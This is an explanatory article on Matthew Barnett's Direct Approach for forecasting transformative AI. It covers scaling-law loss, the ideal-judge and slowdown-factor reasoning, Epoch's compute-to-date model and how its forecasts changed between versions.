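# Matthew Barnett's Direct Approach to forecasting transformative AI, and how it held up

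## What Barnett proposed, and what it was meant to replace

The Direct Approach is a method for forecasting the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, proposed it in February 2023 in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu gave the mathematics in a report, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). The method starts with the training loss, which developers track whenever they train a language model. It estimates how much computing power would bring the loss low enough for the model's writing to pass as an expert's over the length of a scientific paper. It then uses projections of spending, hardware and algorithms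 to convert that amount into a date.

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Training means running the model over a lot of human text and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next.

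Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its penalty for that token is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. The loss is the average penalty. Barnett explained the idea with coins in an earlier post, *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021). Against a fair coin no forecaster can do better than an average penalty of 1 bit per flip. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best forecaster gets down to about 0.47 bits, and no further, because what remains is the coin's own unpredictability. That floor is called entropy. English has one too: "homework" is a good guess after "The dog ate my", but nobody can work out a whole poem from its first word. The loss is therefore a sum of two parts:

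cross-entropy loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of text lies from the human one. It is zero only for a perfect model.

Training costs computation, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common approximation, which Barnett and Besiroglu use, is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the losses:

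L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is a scaling law, often called the Chinchilla law after a model the team built with it. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink and the loss falls towards E, the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. A developer can use such a formula to predict a model's loss before training it, but without knowing what that loss means in practice, such as whether the model will be able to write a sound paper.

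### Bio Anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, avoided this problem with a forecast known as Bio Anchors, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation TAI would need. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* puts the draft at over 200 pages, and Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were still "very much in flux".

Barnett summarised its workings in February 2022 in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra built six estimates of the training computation that TAI would take with the algorithms of 2020:

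- The lifetime anchor uses the computation a person's brain performs during childhood.
- The evolution anchor uses the computation evolution performed between the first organisms with neurons and human beings.
- Three neural-network anchors start from the computation a human brain runs on, adjust for less efficient algorithms, and infer how many parameters a comparable model would have and how much data it would need. They differ in how much activity goes into a single useful data point: very little, as when a model predicts a word, or a much longer stretch.
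- The genome anchor ties the number of parameters to the size of the human genome and assumes long stretches of activity per data point.

Cotra spread 90% of her weight over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. To get from computation to a date, she estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much large actors would pay for a training run. According to *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, she put the chance of TAI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

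Barnett called the report the most useful one he had seen on the subject, but argued that it should hardly change anyone's mind. Its distribution gave real weight to everything from 10^24 FLOP, about ten times what OpenAI's GPT-3 took to train in 2020, to 10^50 FLOP, which is 26 orders of magnitude higher. Barnett had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away before he read the report, and he still thought so afterwards. In the 2023 report, Barnett and Besiroglu added that the model has numerous free variables and that forecasts of its type cover only human-level AI, with no milestones on the way. Nobody could check such a forecast against past progress or find out early that it was going wrong.

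In 2022, Barnett also objected that Cotra used single numbers for price, spending and algorithms, so the final distribution left out her uncertainty about them. He thought her hardware forecast was too fast as well, because it had the price of computation halving about every 2.5 years, compared with every 3 to 4 years in the recent record. He wrote that correcting both would make the forecast wider and later. A commenter pointed out that more uncertainty also raises the probability of early dates.

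The commenter's point has held up. In a February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concluded that the forecast was too late mainly because of one of those single numbers. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch later measured a rate near 200%. The wide spread of the anchors mattered much less. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. Barnett was therefore right to distrust the single numbers, though the worst of them erred in the opposite direction from what he expected. The compute requirement, which he went on to replace, was not the main source of the forecast's error.

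### The 2021 attempt and its flaw

Cotra had considered a more obvious method, which was to judge how impressive AI systems are, see how fast they are improving, and extrapolate to the level TAI would need. She set it aside because nobody could say how to measure impressiveness. Barnett thought language models provided a way to measure it.

His 2021 post used perplexity, which is another form of the loss (2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits). Roughly, a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. He based the target on Claude Shannon's estimate from the early 1950s that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 5.6 characters a word, those bounds correspond to a perplexity of about 10 to 155. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of text, already well inside the range. Barnett defined "human-level"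 as the point where the KL divergence reaches zero and the loss equals the entropy of the language. He granted that such a model would strictly be superhuman, since people are not especially good at guessing the next word.

He then collected the record results on eight benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each, and noted when each line crossed Shannon's lower figure of 0.6. The crossings ran from November 2021 to November 2034, averaging the end of 2024. A second way of fitting the lines moved some crossings by up to three years, and he reported that other thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8 moved them by "a few years at most". Barnett concluded that human-level language models would probably come in the mid-2020s, or, more cautiously, that either the trends would soon break or such models would arrive within "the next decade or two". He stressed that this was an exercise in linear regression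 and not his own considered view. In December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he described the exercise as having forecast human-level language models by 2030, the date now usually attached to it. He added that he should perhaps have trusted it. Using ChatGPT had persuaded him that reliable reasoning over long passages, which he had thought was a serious barrier, was an ordinary problem that language models were already making progress on.

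By then he had also seen the flaw in the method. It extended a downward-sloping straight line, which eventually crosses any level, but the scaling law, the best available theory of model training, describes a curve that flattens out above E. On the usual reading, E is the entropy of the text, exactly the value he had called human-level. The 2021 forecast gave a date for reaching that level. Taken at face value, the law implies that reaching it would require infinite parameters and infinite data, and so infinite compute.

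Barnett concluded that he had chosen the wrong threshold, not that human-level AI was impossible. He reasoned that a model would be good enough with a loss slightly above E, so the forecast depended on the size of that gap.

### The new proposal

Barnett asked how much text a judge would need to tell a model's work from a human's. He considered tasks whose automation would be transformative, such as scientific research, which he treated for simplicity as writing good research papers. An average paper is between 3,000 and 10,000 words long. If an expert judge needs more text than that to reliably tell the model's work from a scientist's, the two are indistinguishable over the length of a paper. Barnett's central premise is that indistinguishability implies competence, because if the model's papers were worse in some way, the judge could use the defect to identify them. The KL divergence determines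 how much text an ideal judge would need, the slowdown factor adjusts that amount for human judges, and the scaling law gives the compute at which a model's work becomes indistinguishable over the length of a paper.

Under this premise, imitating researchers is sufficient for automating research but not necessary. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like one. Developers may likewise find a way to automate research that takes less compute than training a model to imitate researchers, so Barnett presented the resulting figure as a soft upper bound on the compute needed.

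He called this the Direct Approach, at first tentatively. According to *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 explainer by the research group Convergence Analysis, the approach is "direct" because it uses measured trends in the performance of AI systems themselves, whereas Cotra had used the brain as a stand-in.

The method appeared in several versions over a few months. The LessWrong post of 10 February 2023 set out the reasoning and linked to the full report and to a code notebook where readers could try their own assumptions. Barnett had not originally planned to include a forecast in the post, but someone persuaded him to add a preliminary chart of dates to make it more interesting. He told readers, "Don't take this plot too seriously." The report is also dated February 2023, but the version on Epoch's site cites a web page consulted on 25 April, so it was still being revised that spring.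 The forecaster Nuño Sempere had written a review of the report by 11 April. A shorter blog post by Barnett and Besiroglu, "The Direct Approach", presented the argument on Epoch's site. It opens with the gap in the scaling laws, which is that predicting when AI will reach some level of ability requires "a way of interpreting the cross-entropy loss" (quoted in the reading log *What I Read*, 2023).

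The dates most people associate with the method come from a later interactive model. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch released this model, by David Atkinson and colleagues, in May 2023. It combines the compute requirement with projections of algorithms, investment and hardware to give a probability of TAI for each year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* went through several changes to its inputs and code. In March 2024 Epoch switched off the interactive controls but left the code available.

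### What Barnett claimed for it

Barnett described three advantages of his method over Bio Anchors. It was simpler, with fewer free parameters. It applied to many tasks, including ordinary ones, so forecasters could test it in the near term. And experiments could reduce its uncertainty, especially experiments on how much text people need to recognise a machine's writing.

Barnett's claim of simplicity holds for half of the forecast, the estimate of how much compute is required. That estimate rests on a scaling law, a length of text and an allowance for human judges, which is much simpler than weighting six biological anchors. The other half, which turns compute into a date, needs the same projections of compute prices, spending and algorithmic progress that Cotra needed. One early commenter welcomed this because he considered that breakdown the useful core of Bio Anchors and the comparisons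 with brains dispensable. Barnett did enter the projections as ranges, as he had said Cotra should.

Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method by calculating how much compute it predicts is needed to master tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the results with the compute those games had actually required. They expected experiments to narrow the forecast by several orders of magnitude, but they had not run any, and they acknowledged in their conclusion that the method had not yet been tested empirically. The advantage over Bio Anchors was real, but in 2023 it depended on what others might later do with the method.

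Barnett acknowledged several weaknesses. He called his interpretation of the loss "somewhat dubious", because it is unclear how much about a model's abilities can be inferred from its loss alone. The method also extrapolates scaling laws over many orders of magnitude, as Bio Anchors does. He advised against putting much trust in the particular law he used, which was derived from internet text rather than scientific papers. Finally, the upper bound might be too far above the true requirement to be of much use.

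Near the top of the post, Barnett warned that the framework "might end up being useless for forecasting TAI", which he considered the most likely outcome. But he thought existing models of TAI timelines were probably worse. In the comments, he told a critic that he was trying to build something better than Bio Anchors and had "probably succeeded even with all these flaws". Epoch later added a similar warning to the interactive model, saying that its outputs should not be taken as its authors' all-things-considered views.

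A reader objected that science requires looking at the world, which a model trained on text does not do. Barnett agreed, and replied that he was mainly trying to predict when language models could reason reliably at a human level over long sequences. He acknowledged that he had not defended the post's assumption that such models would lead to TAI, and that he found it questionable himself.

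## From training loss to a compute requirement

### Imitation as an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu use chess to illustrate the premise that a model is competent if its output can't be distinguished from an expert's. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Almost every game is shorter than that, so the model should play about as well as a grandmaster. The compute needed for that degree of imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for grandmaster-level chess.

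One commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* thought the corresponding bound for research was far too high. The commenter argued that people take six or seven orders of magnitude longer than a model to produce a paper, so a model that could write new ones would be "ridiculously overpowered". Epoch AI considered the bound unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models that predict text remain the dominant approach. To correct for the overestimate, the interactive model moves each requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30.

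The same commenter also doubted the premise, arguing that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that matches the existing literature might only be able to rehash it. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that GPT-3.5 could already write poems that went beyond its training text. New poems are weak evidence that a model can make discoveries. But the premise can still hold if the judge is good enough to recognize the model when its papers only rework known results.

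### Reading the loss as a KL divergence

If E in the scaling law is the entropy of the text, the rest of the loss is the KL divergence:

L − E = A/N^α + B/D^β

For each compute budget C, Barnett and Besiroglu choose the model size N and the amount of data D that make this sum smallest, given that 6ND = C. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay explaining the Direct Approach, reduces the result to one line:

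L − E ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

Loss is measured in nats per token. A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and equals about 1.44 bits. The exponent relating divergence to compute is αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15 with the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponent is so small, halving the divergence takes about a hundred times as much compute.

The commenter objected that E is the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would reach in the limit, so it is not necessarily related to the entropy of language. Other architectures would have a different E. Barnett agreed, but argued that E should approach the entropy of the text if the model can learn a wide enough range of functions. He conceded that the Chinchilla models probably would not reach that entropy, because they can process only a limited amount of text at a time.

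Independent estimates of the entropy cannot settle the matter. Liu converts the published E of 1.69 nats per token to about 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates cluster around 0.8. But most of those are upper bounds, and the conversion depends heavily on how a program splits text into tokens. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 paper on measuring entropy with language models, describes accurate estimates from the best text predictors as computationally infeasible for now.

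A small error in E could greatly change the compute requirement. Suppose E is 0.01 nats above the true entropy. The KL divergence could then never fall below 0.01, and an ideal judge would need at most about 230 tokens to identify the model. A human judge who needed ten times as many would still need only 2,300 tokens, less than half a paper, so no amount of compute would be enough. If E is below the true entropy, the method overestimates the compute required.

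The commenter also asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning, when people are probably worse at predicting tokens than any GPT model. Barnett replied that several readers of his draft had made the same mistake. The method depends on how well people recognise a model's writing, not on how well they predict tokens.

Barnett had a weaker answer to the objection that web text is not science. Losses differ from one kind of text to another, and the scaling laws probably do too. Another reader noted that developers may already have used nearly all the scientific papers they can get. More web text could then keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science. The reader who had said that science requires looking at the world added that training on such observations might follow a different scaling law, and might even reduce the "irreducible" loss. Barnett replied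 that he used the Chinchilla law because it was the best available, and that he had no scaling data for scientific tasks.

Later work has strengthened this objection. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* reports on more than 2,000 models trained on 23 versions of a text collection, filtered, rewritten or deduplicated in different ways. Changing the architecture mainly shifts the scaling law's coefficients, A and B, but changing the data also shifts the exponents. Over the ten orders of magnitude that Barnett's extrapolation can span, a small change in an exponent matters more than almost anything else. However, a commenter who had used the Chinchilla law to forecast GPT-4 found that calculated losses correlated well with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, so loss on web text carries some information about ability, at least within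 the range that developers have already covered.

### How much text an ideal judge needs

An ideal judge knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token next. The judge begins with even odds and updates them after every token. If a human would have written that token with probability 2% and the model with probability 1%, the odds in favour of a human double. On a logarithmic scale these updates add up, and on average each token moves the judge towards the truth by the KL divergence. The judge stops on reaching a chosen level of confidence. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test, and the average amount of text it takes is roughly

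tokens ≈ constant / (L − E)

Liu has the judge stop at odds of 10 to 1, which makes the constant ln 10, or about 2.30. Barnett and Besiroglu's chart uses 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, and their formula allows for the judge sometimes reaching the wrong verdict, which makes their constant about 1.76. With this constant the judge stops sooner, so a model needs about six times as much compute to last for the same length of text. Both results are averages. In a single trial, the odds rise and fall before they reach the threshold.

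The formula requires the judge to stop close to the chosen level of confidence. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that this condition fails if the model's output is nearly perfect except for an occasional obvious tell, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures, because one tell can take the judge from doubt to near certainty.

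To see how much this could matter, suppose a model writes exactly like a human, except that each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being something no human would write. That adds only about 0.001 nats to its loss, because developers measure the loss on human text, which never contains such tokens. By Liu's formula, an ideal judge would need about 2,300 tokens to identify the model, and a human judge with a slowdown of 10 would need about 23,000. But both would usually catch it within the first 1,000 or so. Sempere did not expect the stopping assumption to introduce much error, and he may be right about typical text, but a model with rare, blatant faults would need more compute than the method estimates.

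Barnett and Besiroglu also treat language as stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading, and ergodic, meaning that one sufficiently long text is representative of all texts. Under these conditions, a theorem guarantees that the evidence per token converges to the KL divergence. They acknowledge that real language meets neither condition, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back, but they consider the approximation useful. One commenter argued that it biases the forecast towards early dates, because what people write depends on events outside the text that the model has no access to, which makes passing for human harder than the formula implies. Sempere wondered whether texts that report new discoveries could be ergodic at all, though he had not thought the question through. The theorem also describes the long-run average, whereas a paper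 is only a few thousand tokens on a single subject.

### The slowdown factor

No person can calculate these probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human judges respond to evidence as an ideal judge would, only more weakly. If the slowdown factor is s, each piece of evidence moves a human's log-odds 1/s as far as it would move an ideal judge's, so the human needs s times as much text. They also offer a second interpretation, in which the human notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence but uses it correctly, which gives the same result on average.

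Epoch AI polled its staff for a value for the slowdown. The median was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. On the second interpretation, a slowdown of 53 means that an expert picks up about 2% of the available evidence. Epoch described this parameter as perhaps the most subjective in the model, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognise a model's text.

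Sempere found the weak-updating version irritating because judges who updated too slowly could notice this, estimate their slowdown and correct for it. A judge with a slowdown of 10 who claimed 90% confidence would have evidence favoring that answer by more than a billion to one, and would soon learn from always being right that 90% was too low. The version in which judges overlook most of the evidence avoids this problem. Sempere suspected that people also misread some evidence, taking signs of a human as signs of a machine and the reverse. Such judges would take longer and reach the wrong answer more often, which a slowdown factor alone does not capture.

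The slowdown factor also weakens Barnett's premise. A human judge misses most of the defects that an ideal judge could use to identify a model's papers. By the time a judge with a slowdown of 50 reaches odds of 10 to 1, an ideal judge reading the same text would have reached about 10^50 to 1. The formula does not distinguish between evidence from odd punctuation and evidence from bad reasoning. The premise holds if experts overlook only the punctuation, but if they also overlook subtle errors of reasoning, a model could pass the test while being a worse scientist. Because the judge misses more, a higher slowdown both lowers the compute requirement and makes passing the test a weaker sign of competence.

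Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The researchers would compare the number of words with what an ideal judge would need. Repeating this with different models would show whether the factor is constant, as the method requires. Liu objected that nobody knows the true probability of a human writing a given passage, and suggested asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since researchers can calculate the probabilities for both.

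Liu also made a rough estimate from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game where people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They guessed correctly 60 to 70% of the time. Liu estimated that each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens, so players gathered about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the Chinchilla law, an ideal judge facing GPT-4 would gather about 0.14 nats per token, which implies a slowdown factor between 5 and 14.

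That is well below the staff poll's median, but it is a rough estimate. The game used several bots, and Liu had a compute figure only for GPT-4. The players were members of the public who exchanged messages of at most 100 characters, whereas the method concerns experts reading papers. The players could also ask questions, which should make a bot easier to detect. GPT-4 had also been trained further as a chat assistant, so a scaling law for predicting web text may not describe how it chats.

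### How long the text has to be

The remaining input is the k-performance a model needs, meaning how many tokens a human judge should have to read before telling its work from an expert's. Epoch AI based this on the length of a paper. The average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages, which at 500 words a page and three quarters of a word per token comes to 5,600 tokens. (Epoch's page gives the last figure as "0.75 tokens/word", but the total is right only with words per token.)

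In the comments on Barnett's post, one reader questioned whether the length of the finished paper was the right measure, since an equation that describes reality may be very short even though finding it requires keeping many things in mind at once. Barnett's post had allowed for uncertainty about the length. The Epoch staff poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000. Using that median instead of a paper length of 5,600 tokens multiplies the compute requirement by more than 5,000.

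### A worked example

Combining the steps gives Liu's formula for how long a model can pass as human:

tokens ≈ s × ln 10 × C^0.154 / 1070

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With a slowdown of 10, the formula gives it a length of about 170 tokens, or 150 words. Reaching 5,600 tokens takes about 10^35 FLOP at a slowdown of 10 and about 4 × 10^30 at a slowdown of 50. Doubling the length takes 100 times as much compute, so raising the slowdown from 10 to 50 lowers the requirement by a factor of more than 30,000.

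These two results almost match the central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP that Barnett gave in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, assuming the algorithms of 2022. He based that range on how long a text Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently. On his chart, someone who thought it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would infer a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50, and could follow the lines for those values up to the length of a paper. He put a "reasonable hard upper bound" at 10^40 FLOP. This way of choosing the slowdown is convenient, but it tests whether the text is coherent rather than whether a judge can tell that a model wrote it. A model's argument may stop making sense long before a judge notices, or its style may reveal that a model wrote the text while the argument is still coherent.

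### The corrected scaling law

The constants in the example turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which Barnett co-wrote, reconstructed the data from the DeepMind team's plots and fitted the law again. The published formula did not fit the data, and it disagreed with the team's two other ways of estimating how to divide compute between model size and data. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The paper traces these problems to a fitting program that stopped before it reached the best answer, and to rounding of the published constants, which biased the formula's predictions.

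The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Put through the same steps, these constants give L − E ≈ 2710 / C^0.178. The larger exponent means that doubling the length takes about 50 times the compute instead of about 90. For a 5,600-token paper and a judge who stops at 10 to 1, the requirements change as follows:

| Slowdown factor | Original constants | Corrected constants |
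|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10^35 FLOP | 4 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 50 | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 290 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The correction lowers the requirement by about two orders of magnitude at a slowdown of 50 and by about two and a half at a slowdown of 10. At a slowdown of 290, the upper end of the staff poll, the corrected requirement is below the compute GPT-4 used, so GPT-4 should have been able to write whole papers that experts could not tell from a scientist's. It could not, so either the slowdown for papers must be lower or one of the method's other assumptions is wrong. Liu's estimate also changes, because the corrected law puts GPT-4 closer to human text. The same game results then imply a slowdown of roughly 3 to 8, which cancels part of the reduction in the requirement.

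In a separate discrepancy, Epoch AI's model page gives A as 306, while the DeepMind paper gives 406.4, the value that produces Liu's 1070. The 306 looks like a typo. If the model did use it, the compute requirement would be too low by a factor of a little over two, which is negligible here.

The new constants are not final either. The blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (Shape of Code, 2024) reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data from the plots. The fitting procedure also involves arbitrary choices. It starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the limits and spacing of that starting grid as "entirely heuristic". Refitting the same experiments moved E by 0.13 nats, about 30 times the gap between L and E that a paper-length imitation requires at a slowdown of 10.

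The extrapolation also assumes that developers can find enough fresh text of the kind DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. At a slowdown of 50, the corrected law requires about 350 trillion tokens, some 250 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. At a slowdown of 10, it requires about 28 quadrillion, or 20,000 times Chinchilla's total.

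## From a compute requirement to a date, and what Barnett himself expected

### How Epoch's model turns FLOP into years

Epoch's interactive model compares the compute requirement with the compute that the largest training run could use in each year:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

The last term accounts for better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less computation. A model that needs 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of 2023 might need only 10^29 a few years later. The program repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing the requirement and the growth rates from probability distributions. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

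Epoch AI assumes that spending on training starts at $61 million in 2023, based on a tentative estimate of what GPT-4 cost, and grows by 146% to 246% a year. Growth slows as spending nears a ceiling, set as a share of world output with a median of about 0.14%. Once spending reaches that ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the world economy.

A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023, based on a $5,000 chip performing about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second for three years. The amount of compute per dollar rises as chips get faster and as designers specialise them for AI, though specialisation can raise it by at most a factor of 250.

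For algorithmic progress, the model starts from the rate that Besiroglu and his Epoch colleague Ege Erdil measured in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It then corrects for how well that rate carries over to potentially transformative models, using a staff poll with a median answer of about two thirds. The limit on the total gain also came from a poll, with a median of about five orders of magnitude.

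### Two adjustments to the requirement

The scaling law's raw estimate of the compute required for TAI assigns some probability to amounts that developers have already used without producing it. Epoch corrects for this by treating the arrival of TAI as a random event whose yearly rate rises as training runs get larger. The rate is (C/T)^0.3, where C is the compute of the largest run and T is the requirement. The model then accounts for TAI not arriving during eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25.

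This lowers the weight of small requirements gradually. Before the program rescales the total to 1, the formula leaves a requirement of 10^23 FLOP with about 0.2% of its original weight, one of 10^25 with about 22%, and one of 10^30 with about 95%.

The second adjustment works in the opposite direction. It shifts the estimate two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP, which turns Barnett's central range of 10^30 to 10^35 into roughly 10^29 to 10^32. The size of the shift is a judgment about how loose the upper bound is, and Epoch gives no derivation for it.

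### One run, step by step

In 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In the middle of Epoch's range, spending grows by 196% a year, which is a factor of 2.96. Epoch states no single rate for hardware but uses 30% a year as an example of fast improvement. Two thirds of 0.4 orders of magnitude is about 0.27, so algorithms contribute a factor of 1.84. Together:

2.96 × 1.30 × 1.84 ≈ 7.1 times more effective compute each year, or 0.85 orders of magnitude

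A requirement of 10^29 FLOP is 3.6 orders of magnitude above the starting point, so effective compute would reach it after a little over four years, in 2027. The training run would cost about $6 billion. Without a spending ceiling, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP would take just under eight years. But spending would pass the median ceiling of about $200 billion before then, which delays the date by about half a year, to 2031.

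Once spending reaches its ceiling, effective compute grows by a factor of only about 2.4 a year. Raising the requirement by a factor of 1,000 then adds almost eight years, compared with about three and a half while spending is growing freely. The limit on algorithmic progress eventually slows growth further. As a result, pessimistic assumptions move the model's dates much more than optimistic ones do.

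The technical appendix to Epoch's page uses older growth rates than the main text. In the appendix, spending grows by 62.7% a year and algorithms improve by 0.55 orders of magnitude a year before the correction. With these rates, effective compute grows by a factor of about 4.9 a year, and both dates come about a year later, in 2028 and 2032. The difference is small because the appendix's faster algorithmic progress offsets much of its slower spending growth.

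Two formulas in the appendix also seem to contain misprints. One applies the 250-fold limit on specialisation as a minimum instead of a maximum. The other gives a chip a working life of about ten months, while the text gives three years.

### How the dates changed between versions

Barnett first mentioned a result in December 2022, two months before he published the method. He reported in *Updating my AI timelines* that a model he had built to forecast TAI gave a median of 2037, and that he trusted it more than his intuition that TAI would arrive much later.

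In the chart Barnett added to the February 2023 post, the probability that TAI already existed was about 12%, slightly more than the 11% for the years up to 2027. One reader commented that something must be wrong. Barnett replied that he had chosen the inputs without checking whether they implied that TAI had already arrived. Cotra had handled the same problem by cutting off the impossible part of her distribution and rescaling the rest, but he did not yet know how best to do this. He did not think 12% was that bad for a model built this way. Another reader ran the accompanying notebook and got a median of about 2041.

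Epoch's 2023 version adjusted for the fact that TAI had not yet arrived. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* averaged five runs with the default settings and found a median of 2036. On 20 October 2023, Epoch changed its range for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, because the earlier range followed only the largest training runs and Epoch now considered the trend across all significant runs a better guide. It also slightly raised its range for algorithmic progress. In January 2024, Henshall's TIME article *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* reported a median of 2033. The final version of Epoch's page gives a median of 2029.

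| Version | Median | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's model, December 2022 | 2037 | |
| Chart and notebook, February 2023 | about 2041 | about 12% that TAI already exists |
| Epoch defaults, before October 2023 | 2036 | 70% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Epoch defaults, January 2024 | 2033 | 10% by 2025, 79% by 2100 |
| Epoch's final page | 2029 | 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050, 91% by 2100 |

Epoch's log of changes does not explain the last step, from 2033 to 2029. The probability of TAI by 2100 also rose, from 79% to 91%. Something other than the growth rates probably changed, because faster growth mainly brings the date forward, and the chance of reaching TAI at all depends more on the compute requirement and the limits on growth. A citation of "the Direct Approach forecast" is ambiguous unless it gives the version.

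### How much the assumptions matter

Convergence Analysis varied the inputs to the version with the 2033 median. Narrowing the slowdown factor's 80% range from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039. A range of 2 to 5, which assumes judges almost as good as an ideal one, moved it to 2076. Requiring an AI to pass for human over ten times as much text moved it to 2057. Under the original scaling law, that change multiplies the raw compute requirement by about three million. The earliest median the group could produce was 2025, because the forecasting model already assumes that TAI has not arrived at 10^25 FLOP.

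Convergence Analysis also put the corrected scaling law into Barnett's notebook, which by then gave a median of 2054. The median fell to 2044, and the probability of TAI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. These dates are not directly comparable with Epoch's, because the notebook and the interactive model use different assumptions, but they suggest that the correction could move the forecast by about a decade.

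The forecast date depends as much on the growth rates as on the compute requirement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, about half of them forecasters with strong records and half experts, predicted, among other things, spending on AI and progress in algorithms. The forecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts expected 6% to 20%. Epoch's range at the time was 34% to 91%. Putting the forecasters' estimates into Epoch's model moved its median date from 2036 to 2065, and using the experts' estimates moved it to 2052.

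Even so, the model gave much higher probabilities than the people who had supplied the inputs. It put the probability of TAI by 2070 at 53% with the forecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly, the forecasters said 3.75% and the experts said 16%. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since the survey counted TAI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. But the gap is so wide that most of the forecasters and experts would probably have rejected the model's premise as well.

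Epoch's model assumes that AI does not speed up its own development, whereas Tom Davidson's takeoff model lets partial automation increase investment and research. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* used Barnett's 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP as the training requirement in Davidson's model and got dates from 2029 to 2044. Doubling the assumed returns to software research, which the commenter thought fitted the data better, gave 2027 to 2033. According to Barnett, Davidson's default inputs give full automation around 2040, or in 2053 without the effects of partial automation.

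Liu reached by far the latest date, 2133. With a slowdown factor of 10, a model that could pass for human over a 4,000-word paper would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute. Liu put GPT-4's cost at $10 million, so the larger model would cost about 200 years of world output. If the world spent half its income on the model and its economy grew by 2% a year, paying for it would take 110 years.

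Liu's calculation leaves out cheaper hardware and better algorithms. At the middle of Epoch's ranges, these together multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by 1,000 every eight years, for as long as the trends continue. Liu offered the result as a reason to think that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT, and it works better as an argument for that than as a forecast.

### What is supposed to happen on the date

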